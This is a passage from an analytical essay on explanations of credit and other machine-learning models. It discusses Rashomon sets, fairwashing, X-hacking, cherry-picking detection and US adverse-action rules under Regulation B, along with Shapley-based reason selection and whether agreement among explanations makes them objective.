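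A range is less likely than a single figure to reflect one analyst's choices, but it can be wide. In simulations that fitted straight-line models to a mildly curved relationship, intervals based on the range were two to four times as wide as standard ones. They still contained the true reliance as often as intended at a level of curvature where the standard intervals had begun to miss it too often. With more curvature, both kinds of interval missed it too often. Calculating the range also requires searching the whole Rashomon set, which in 2018 was an open problem for neural networks.

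A person refused a loan might object that none of this answers their question, because they are entitled to know how the model used in their case produced the refusal. Rawal and colleagues defend a similar principle, which they call model relativism: an explanation should depend on the model in use, so if two models make similar predictions in different ways, their explanations should show the difference.

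Suppose the lender's model puts a weight of 0.8 on agency A's score and 0.2 on agency B's, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted value above zero. A new applicant has a score of 0.5 from B, but an error in A's file produces a score of −1.5. The prediction is −1.1, so the lender refuses the loan. Averaging importance over good models would give A and B equal importance, and the range across those models would be 1 to 3 for each. Neither result would show the applicant that correcting A's file matters most.

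When several models make the same prediction for a case, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes averaging the rank correlations between their explanations to check whether they also agree on the reasons. If the average is below 0.5, it advises against giving any single model's explanation as the official reason. In the study's tests, a further model agreed with the others in 89.2% of cases that scored above 0.7 and 34.1% of those below 0.5, although the thresholds came from the same datasets. The score is useful to a lender that is still choosing a model. Once the lender has used a model to refuse someone, an accurate explanation of that model remains accurate even if the alternatives disagree.

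The alternatives can still matter to the applicant. A model with a weight of 0.2 on agency A would have predicted past applicants' outcomes equally well, but it would have given this applicant a value of 0.1, and the lender would have approved the loan. Explaining the lender's model can identify A's score as the reason for the refusal, but only comparing that model with other good ones can show that the refusal depended on which one the lender happened to choose.

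## Choosing an explanation because of what it says

A lender that has to explain a refusal often has several accurate explanations to choose from, and it may have reasons to prefer one. One might mention a missed payment and another the applicant's sex. By choosing between them, the lender can mislead the applicant without saying anything false. Economists would call this a moral hazard, because the lender chooses the explanation while the applicant suffers most of the harm from a bad choice.

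### Fair-looking explanations of an unfair model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, asked whether a company could explain an unfair model with a simpler one that looked fair. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' chances of getting a particular prediction:

unfairness = | P(prediction is yes, group 1) − P(prediction is yes, group 2) |

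They trained one random forest to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another to predict whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. They then generated many rule lists that imitated each forest. Among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, they kept the one with the highest fidelity.

| Forest's task | Groups differ by | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
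|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing program ranked sex as the second most important feature in the income forest but the least important in its rule list. The reoffending rule list hides its forest's behavior less convincingly. Its predictions differ from the forest's for a quarter of the defendants, so an auditor who asked for its fidelity would have grounds to reject it.

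A rule list can look much fairer than a forest and still have high fidelity, because changing a few decisions can narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a lender's forest approves 300 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A rule list that makes the same decisions as the forest, except that it approves 36 more women, has a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 96.4%.

An auditor could compare fidelity between the groups, which in this example is 100% for men and 92.8% for women. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out that some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate, so a difference does not prove fairwashing. The comparison would also miss a misleading list whose errors were equally common in both groups.

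Aïvodji and colleagues also explained individual predictions, including those for 2,634 women whom the income forest had placed in the lower group. For each woman, they found a rule list that agreed with the forest about her and showed no unfairness among similar people. This result is weaker than it sounds because each list had to match the forest only for that one woman, so a list that predicted a low income for everybody would have passed.

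### Trust in a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how much the choice of explanation affects people's trust in a model. They recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and first asked them which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

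Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. It was 83% accurate at predicting whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some students and find out whether they would accept it once they knew how it worked.

In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, assigned at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

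| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations had similar fidelity, so the difference in trust must come mostly from the features they mentioned. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared. Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is less likely to be. The effect appeared even though the researchers had told the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

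The researchers designed the explanations around the students' own preferences, so the experiment shows what a determined provider could achieve rather than what a typical explanation does. The six remaining students could explore different explanations for themselves, and only one trusted the model.

Explanations can also make people more confident even when nobody chose the explanations to mislead. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied 3,735 cases of people working with AI and found that explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance.

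### X-hacking

In p-hacking, a researcher analyses the data in many ways and reports only the analyses that give a statistically significant result. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *X-Hacking*. An analyst who wants a particular conclusion can try many models and report one whose explanation supports it. Each decision, such as how to handle missing values, may be defensible by itself. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which trains and compares many models, makes this search easy.

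The study used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The baseline for each was a random forest with default settings, and a model counted as defensible if it was at least as accurate as the baseline. In the first experiment, an ordinary AutoML program spent an hour searching for models based on accuracy alone. The researchers then checked whether the baseline's most important feature, measured by average SHAP value, had dropped out of the top three. In about a third of the datasets, it stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. In roughly another third, it dropped out in almost all of the more accurate models.

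In the second experiment, the search looked for accurate models that gave a chosen feature a low SHAP value. It covered the top four features in each dataset, 92 in all. Guided search, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, was on average three times as fast as random search for most features. Neither kind of search found a defensible model for 20 of the 92 features (22%). An analyst could not necessarily hide the other 72, because a search could succeed by lowering a feature's SHAP value only slightly. A stricter test was to push the most important feature out of the top three. Guided search did this within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

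A more accurate model that ranks the features differently may be a better guide than the baseline, which was an untuned forest. The problem is reporting one result without mentioning that other good models give different ones. In a heart disease dataset, for example, several models that beat the baseline reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could publish any one of them as evidence that being tall protects the heart.

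Redundant features make X-hacking easier. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, importance could shift between two features that carried the same information, with no loss of accuracy. Less importance could shift when the features shared less information. The same kind of shift can occur between two credit agencies' scores if they are identical.

They conclude that if all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the accuracy. This is too strong if accuracy means the share of correct labels. Suppose salary alone determines every approval. A model could still let an unrelated feature move an applicant's predicted probability of approval between 90% and 95%, which would change that feature's SHAP value without changing any decision.

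AutoML programs may also differ in how much room they leave for this. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured it across all the models a program produces that are nearly as accurate as its best:

hackability = 1 − (largest share of these models that have the same feature in their top *k*)

A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely agreed feature is in the top *k* of only 40% of the models. In tests on 28 datasets, Woźnica and colleagues found users of the program H2O considerably more exposed than users of AutoGluon. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because they used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but calculated importance from the network's weights for H2O's deep-learning models. A score of zero shows only that the models agree on one important feature, so they could all rank salary highly and still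 disagree about race.

To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers with access to the data run their own search and plot how often each explanation occurs. A reported explanation that rarely occurs would be suspicious. Reviewers could also compare the analyst's code with the published description and with normal practice in the field. Neither check is conclusive, because an honest analyst may have a good reason to use an unusual model, and a dishonest one may want an explanation that is common.

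### Motives and opposing interests

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes why a provider might select explanations deliberately. One motive is to avoid liability, by hiding discrimination or blaming an accident on human error instead of a faulty system. Another is to promote a belief. A campaigner with a model of how well immigrants integrate could choose explanations that emphasise language skills and leave out government support. The third is profit. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have led to an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside it.

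A provider can discriminate through its explanations even when the model is fair. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that gives favoured applicants advice they can easily follow, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells others to make large changes to their income. All of these scenarios are hypothetical.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the choice of explanation depends on whether the provider and the recipient want the same thing. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, several explanations are useful because everyone wants the most informative one. In an adversarial setting, such as a customer challenging a bank's refusal, the bank has no incentive to choose an explanation that would help the customer's case.

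The bank also has many explanations to choose from. In a dataset of German credit applications, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual. In a simple artificial example, changing the reference data for SHAP moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner cannot show that the bank chose the wrong explanation. The examiner could check whether an explanation is consistent with the model only by running the model, and an examiner who can run it can test it for discrimination directly. They conclude that post hoc explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings.

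This is a strong argument against relying on a bank's explanations in an audit, but applicants usually cannot run the model. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that earning £4,000 more would have led to approval, the explanation is useful even if the lender chose it to avoid mentioning something else. The applicant still cannot find out what the lender left out.

The line between cooperative and adversarial settings is also less clear than the examples suggest. Bordt and colleagues count scientific discovery as cooperative, but a scientist who needs a publishable result may not want the same thing as the readers, which is why X-hacking is a risk.

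### Habit and deliberate selection

Goethals and colleagues do not count it as manipulation when a provider gives an unhelpful explanation by accident. An analyst who always uses SHAP because it is the default, or because colleagues use it, is selecting an explanation but not manipulating anyone. Choosing by intuition is harder to classify. An analyst who keeps whichever explanation looks most plausible may be honest, but the reader may get the same explanation a dishonest analyst would have chosen.

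Krishna and colleagues provide some evidence about how people choose explanations in good faith. Many of the data scientists they surveyed fell back on a favourite method or on intuition.

There is much less evidence about deliberate selection. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild". In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking among seven causes of bad explanations, and call for research on how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Manipulation would be hard to detect, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

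### What an auditor can detect

In January 2026, Hinns and colleagues tested how hard it would be to detect cherry-picking in counterfactual explanations. They assume that the provider has a rule for ranking the possible explanations, such as preferring the one that changes the fewest features. An explanation is cherry-picked if another ranks higher by that rule. For example, a lender with this rule might tell a rejected woman that she needed to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. If changing only her gender would also have reversed the decision, the lender's explanation was cherry-picked, because it changes two features instead of one.

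They simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status, using a random forest trained on census data. They then considered auditors with different amounts of access:

- **All the code, settings and random seeds.** When the provider's stated rule was to prefer the smallest overall change, the first ten cases were enough to expose the selection. When the stated rule was to change the fewest features, the first ten cases showed nothing wrong, and only 8 of the first 100 did.
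- **Some of the procedure.** An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds might look for explanations of unusually low quality. But in 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better.
- **Only the explanations.** Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if the auditor can assume nothing about the model, the method or the ranking rule.

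More basically, even full access would not reveal whether the provider had looked at the candidate explanations first and then announced a reasonable rule that favours the one it wants. Rerunning the code would confirm that the announced procedure produces that explanation, but not that the provider had tried no others.

The experiments used one dataset and mainly one program for generating counterfactuals, so the exact numbers may differ in other settings. They also tested whether the selection of explanations can be detected, which can be harder than detecting the discrimination it hides. An auditor who can run the lender's model can change an applicant's recorded sex and see whether the decision changes, whatever explanation the lender gave. This test would miss discrimination through a stand-in for sex, such as marital status, unless the auditor varied that too.

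### Fixing the method in advance

Because selection is hard to detect afterwards, most proposals try to prevent it. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting, including the random seeds and the amount of computation. For methods that involve chance, they suggest declaring the seeds in advance or combining results from several seeds. For research, Sharma and colleagues suggest preregistration, in which analysts publish their plan before starting. The plan would have to cover all the models and settings that an AutoML program might search.

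*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to enforce such a commitment without revealing the model. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to one set of model weights and explanation settings. It then supplies each explanation with a mathematical proof that the agreed procedure produced it. A lender could no longer rerun LIME for one applicant until it gave a convenient answer.

A commitment does not prevent the lender from choosing a convenient method at the start. The lender could commit to Shapley values with a reference applicant of the same age as the real applicant, which would hide age discrimination, and every proof would still be valid. It could also have tried several models and methods on past applicants before committing to one.

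It therefore matters who chooses the method. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation, with input from the people affected, and want independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. Hinns and colleagues also favour common standards for each field, such as banking. A standard would take the choice away from the lender, but it would have to specify which question the explanation should answer.

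Strict rules would also hinder legitimate changes of method. Jane, the bank's data scientist, switched methods because the stakeholders kept asking new questions. If she kept a dated record of every explanation she produced, she could still switch methods, and others could see what she had tried. Nobody could be certain that the record was complete, but an honest analyst could at least use it to show how they reached the final explanation.

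Fixing the method in advance also keeps honest analysts from trying methods until an explanation matches their expectations. It helps less with choices made out of habit. An analyst who always uses the software's default baseline has already fixed the method, but every explanation still depends on that default.

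## Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit, but federal law lets them choose the method for selecting those reasons. Two methods that the regulator accepts can rank different reasons first for the same applicant and model.

### What lenders have to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, lenders that refuse an application have had to send an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons or tells applicants they have a right to ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for this requirement in the law's history. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn where they fell short can correct errors or improve their finances.

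The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can't simply copy the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. If the model passes an application and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, so an explanation of the model would not be enough.

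The notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation also does not require any one method for selecting the reasons.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on its sample checklist unless the reasons they ticked were specific and accurate. It withdrew both in 2025, along with other guidance, but the statute and the official interpretation stayed in force.

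In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Its page on *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and left the duty to give reasons in place. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court that October.

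### Two official benchmarks

The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and compares the total with a passing score. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

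| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average for just-passing applicants | 22 | 28 |
| Shortfall | **12** | 8 |
| Average for all applicants | 24 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 14 | **20** |

The main reason for refusal is income under the first method and credit history under the second. The average for all applicants can be higher than the average for those who just passed, because many applicants pass comfortably. With only two factors, the lender could name both and send the same notice whichever method it used. The choice of benchmark matters more when a model uses thirty factors and the notice has room for only four.

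A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either benchmark. Since the two benchmarks can give different results, this allows a wide range of methods. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that it is not clear whether lenders use either benchmark.

The benchmarks are harder to apply to a neural network because the effect of income may depend on the applicant's debts. Income then has no points of its own to compare with an average.

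### A Shapley method for refusals

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for models of this kind. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
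2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate the log-odds of default, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), for the applicant and for the reference. The difference between them is what the reasons have to account for.
4. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, which here is its average effect on the log-odds as the factors switch, in every possible order, from the reference's values to the applicant's.
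5. Report the factors with the largest averages.

With two factors there are only two orders. Let *f*(D, A) be the log-odds when the first factor has the declined applicant's value and the second has the approved reference's. The first factor's contribution is then

½ [ *f*(D, D) − *f*(A, D) ] + ½ [ *f*(D, A) − *f*(A, A) ]

On a scorecard without combined effects, both brackets equal the gap in points between the applicant and the reference. If the lender repeats the calculation with every just-passing applicant as the reference and averages the results, it gets shortfalls of 12 and 8, the same as in the first official method. Averaging over all applicants instead gives 14 and 20. The Shapley procedure therefore extends the official methods to more complicated models, but the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

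Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers. Their neural network used ten features, and they assumed the bank would refuse anyone with a predicted chance of default above 25%. The reference had a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for every feature. For two refusals, the table shows how much of the difference from this reference each factor accounted for.

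| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% chance of default | Applicant with an 85.8% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances owed | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |

Grouping the features made a difference for the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues scored all ten features separately, three measures of late payment came first, second and fourth. In a notice with four reasons, three would have been much the same.

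### Choosing the approved applicant

The reference in this case study had a predicted chance of default of only 1.6%, or −4.12 in log-odds. The threshold for approval was −1.10, and the first applicant was at −0.88. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divides up the whole difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of that difference lies between the threshold and the reference, so the result mostly explains why the applicant was not an excellent borrower.

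Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and resembles the first official benchmark. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold. They discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but point out that the threshold's position is an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

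This is a good argument about what a notice should do, but the law does not require lenders to follow it. The second official benchmark compares the applicant with everyone who applied, however far they were from the threshold.

A lender that compares refused applicants only with those near the approval threshold must still choose which ones to use, and that choice can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five datasets, comparing each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed. Picking the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the refused applicant, instead of picking at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the randomly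 picked applicants, changed it for only about 7%.

One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The contributions below are in log-odds, and a positive number counts against the applicant.

| Factor | Compared with random just-passing applicants | Compared with similar just-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
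| Revolving credit (limit, balance and share in use) | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other factors combined | −0.44 | +0.01 |

The randomly picked applicants also used 53% of their credit on average, so revolving credit did not set this applicant apart from them. The similar applicants had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. They regard the choice between the two groups as a policy decision that the Shapley calculation cannot settle.

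Naming several reasons would not have removed the difference. When the applicant was compared with the random group, revolving credit counted slightly in their favour, so it would not appear in the notice. Length of credit history would come second, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed their simulation so that a long history raised the risk for people who used much of their credit. A notice need not specify whether the history was too long or too short, so the applicant would probably assume that 24 years was too short.

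Many lenders buy explanation software in which someone else has made some of these choices. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports tests of such software by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford professors. The team built a range of lending models and applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools to them. Among other things, it checked whether the tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model. Inconsistent answers would suggest that a lender's choice of supplier affects its notices, but tools could also give consistent answers because they share a default reference.

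A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools could improve measures of fairness by searching for less discriminatory models. Those tools change the model that makes the decisions, whereas choosing a different explanation of the old model would not change its decisions.

### Factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting is much less helpful for dealing with combined effects. They imagine a refused applicant who has a short credit history and is using most of their available credit. Together these two factors raise the log-odds of default by 4, but either alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

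| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the Shapley procedure selects late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had recorded the use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure, which mattered most.

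Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case. But if either problem alone were enough to add the full 4, each would score zero, as a high salary and a guarantor did for the loan applicant who had both, and neither would appear in the notice.

Nair and colleagues divide combined effects so that the contributions add up to the total difference. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a notice only lists factors and need not include how much each contributed. This weakens the case for the Shapley ranking, because counting the 4 points twice does no harm if the notice contains no numbers. The rule against lenders omitting a principal reason doesn't settle the matter either, since it does not define "principal" for factors that act together.

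### Explaining the decision or helping the applicant

Barocas and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to a difference in purpose between two kinds of explanation. Principal reasons justify a decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, which tends to be a large deficiency. Counterfactual explanations are meant to advise the applicant on how to get approved, so they focus on criteria the applicant narrowly missed.

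Nair and colleagues' first applicant shows that the largest factor in a refusal can differ from the one an applicant can most easily change. Length of credit history accounted for most of the difference from the reference, but nobody can quickly acquire an older account. The applicant had also made three credit inquiries in the past 12 months, which added about 1.0 to the log-odds, and an improvement of only 0.22 was needed to change the result. Inquiries did not interact noticeably with other features in this network, so a year without applying for credit would probably have been enough. A notice naming both factors would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that having fewer inquiries could be enough on its own.

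Advice makes further assumptions that are easy to overlook. Barocas and colleagues discuss several:

- **A feature may not correspond to an action.** An applicant told to raise their income might change jobs, which would reset their length of employment and could lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise would improve both features.
- **The scale may be arbitrary.** To decide which change is smallest, a lender has to compare unlike features. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another's might make it $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice.
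- **More may not always be better.** A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more. Someone who followed the advice too enthusiastically could end up worse off.
- **The model may change.** Lenders retrain their models, and the advice may be out of date by the time the applicant has acted on it.
- **Approval may not be the only outcome.** The smallest change might qualify the applicant for a loan at a high interest rate, when a different change would have led to a cheaper one. The lender could choose the version that earns it more.

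Principal reasons share some of these problems, including the need for a common scale. A bare phrase such as "length of employment" is little use if the applicant can't tell whether theirs was too long or too short. But replacing principal reasons with advice would create a different risk, because a method that searches for the easiest change will tend to leave out characteristics that nobody can change. If race had weighed heavily in a refusal, the applicant might hear only about their savings, which would defeat the purpose of a notice required by an anti-discrimination law.

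Correcting errors may not require an explanation method. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct it. The applicant with the wrongly recorded use of credit could then find the mistake whichever reasons the bank had selected. One wrong entry could still be hard to find among hundreds, so the bank could first list the entries whose correction would change the score most. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, that would put use of credit ahead of late payments, although the Shapley ranking leaves use of credit out of a two-reason notice.

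## Whether a selected explanation can be objective

A refusal notice can describe the lender's model accurately and still mislead the applicant about why people default. The notice may correctly list a short credit history as a reason for the model's decision, but another model that predicts defaults equally well might hardly use it. In Hancox-Li's sense, an explanation is objective to the degree that it helps us understand borrowers as well as the model. An analyst who has selected one explanation from many needs a reason to think that it does, and the usual reason offered is that it agrees with the others.

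### The argument from robustness

Hancox-Li's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People sometimes use an explanation of a model to learn about the world, for instance to find out what makes borrowers default.
2. Several explanations may be about equally good by every other standard and still support different conclusions about the world.
3. Presenting one of them as the correct explanation then threatens objectivity, because the conclusion may only reflect the analyst's choice.
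4. When methods that are at least partly independent give the same result, their agreement is evidence of a real pattern.
5. Anyone who uses an explanation to learn about the world should therefore want it to be robust, meaning that several such methods would produce it.

The idea that agreement is evidence of reality predates machine learning, and philosophers often credit it to the biologist Richard Levins. Every model of an animal population simplifies something. If models with different simplifications all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Robustness to small changes in the input also protects against measurement errors. A bank may record salaries only to the nearest £1,000, so an explanation that changes when a salary moves by £200 could be an effect of rounding.

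Hancox-Li asks for robustness only for some purposes. An engineer who only wants to check that a model's calculations work as expected needs an accurate account of that model, whatever other models do. But to improve the model, the engineer must decide which features to combine and which data to collect next, and real relationships are a better guide to that than quirks of one model.

Most machine-learning models predict without representing causes. Hancox-Li argues that real patterns still matter for these models, because a model can indicate that two features interact or that one is a proxy for something else, and other methods can then test this.

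The argument gives a reason to believe what several methods agree on, but much less reason to dismiss what only one of them finds. For example, Bastani and colleagues used a tree to find a link between unrelated diagnoses and lower diabetes risk. A ranking of features missed this link, but that doesn't make it less real.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the methods' errors are independent. Suppose an analyst asks whether a longer credit history lowers the risk of default, and three methods each give the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time and all three are right 51.2% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

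The methods may instead share a flaw, such as running the model on unrealistic inputs. The table keeps each method's error rate at 20% and changes only the share of errors that comes from a flaw that makes all three wrong at once.

| Share of errors due to a common flaw | All three wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| A tenth | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Half | 10.1% | 13.8% |
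| All | 20% | 20% |

Even a small overlap in the methods' errors removes much of the benefit of using several. If half of the errors come from a shared flaw, adding more methods hardly helps, because that flaw alone makes all of them wrong 10% of the time.

Popular explainers overlap in method. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all hide features and run the model on the altered input, and a model built to fool LIME and SHAP can make both attribute its predictions to the same innocuous feature. Explanations of the same model also reflect any errors the model has learned about the world.

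Comparing several models removes that problem but leaves others. A hundred random forests could all rank salary above having a guarantor because impurity importance favours features with many possible split points. Also, if a bank knows who repaid only among the people it approved, every model trained on its records lacks the same information about the people it refused. Agreement among these models would be good evidence of a pattern in the records, but weaker evidence that the pattern holds among borrowers. Checking for the pattern in a different lender's records would be a better test than applying another explanation method.

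Hancox-Li accepts that it is hard to say what makes methods independent, and does not settle in what sense equally accurate models are independent. This is a serious gap, because Hancox-Li concludes that analysts should look for agreement among such models. The argument still works as a comparison, since agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than agreement between near-copies. But nobody can attach a figure such as 0.8% to it without knowing how the errors overlap.

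### What a disagreement means

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. In the example of the saver with two investments, the gradient and gradient × input gave different investments the higher score, and both were correct. An analyst who kept only what the two methods agreed on would discard two correct answers.

Hancox-Li's definition of robustness makes this mistake easy. It treats local, global and counterfactual methods as different routes to the same explanation, although, according to the same paper, each explains something different. That difference alone may account for any failure to converge.

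When two methods estimate the same fact about a model and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two programs estimate the Shapley value of salary for one applicant, with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features, and one reports 0.30 and the other 0.20. At least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. Objectivity in this case means accuracy, and the analyst can find out which estimate is more accurate by drawing more samples, or by calculating the value exactly if the model is small.

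Claims about the world are harder to settle. Sharma and colleagues found that some accurate models of heart disease data implied that height raised the risk, while others implied that it lowered it. Each explanation may describe its own model perfectly, without an error by either explainer. The disagreement shows that the data support either claim about height only weakly, and a better explainer would not change that. Similarly, if two credit agencies have always given identical scores, the only way to tell the scores' effects apart is to find borrowers for whom they differ.

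Hancox-Li's argument is strongest for this last kind of claim. A researcher who reports the height effect from one model without mentioning that comparable models reverse it presents an open question as a finding.

### Conclusions about data in business research

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined 150 business research papers that had used SHAP or LIME. In 63 of them (42%), the researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. Park and Kim, for example, treated SHAP values as guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer. In another 15% of the papers, the wording was ambiguous.

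To test whether such conclusions would be right, the study simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known approval rule and trained a neural network that was 86% accurate. It then used SHAP to explain the approval of one imaginary applicant, a married man of 61 with no late payments. SHAP ranked late payments first, although credit score had the largest effect in the rule. SHAP also gave being married a negative score, although marriage slightly helped applicants under the rule.

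These two discrepancies have different causes. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = βⱼ (*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ)

where βⱼ is the feature's effect. The simulated applicants had 12 late payments on average, so having none was a big advantage for this man. SHAP was right about that, and the mistake would be to read its score as the general effect of a late payment. The formula doesn't excuse the negative score for marriage, since a married applicant is above the average on that feature. The network had presumably learnt a relationship that was not in the rule. Married applicants in the simulation were more likely to have a cosigner, which would have made the two effects hard to separate.

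The study then repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with independent features and no noise, which should have been easy. When there were more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the correct sign less than half the time, and LIME was right only about half the time. SHAP's result is roughly what its formula implies, because about half of all people are below average on any feature, and for them the score has the opposite sign to the effect. This is a serious problem for researchers who read SHAP values as effects, but it is little evidence of how well SHAP measures what it was designed to measure.

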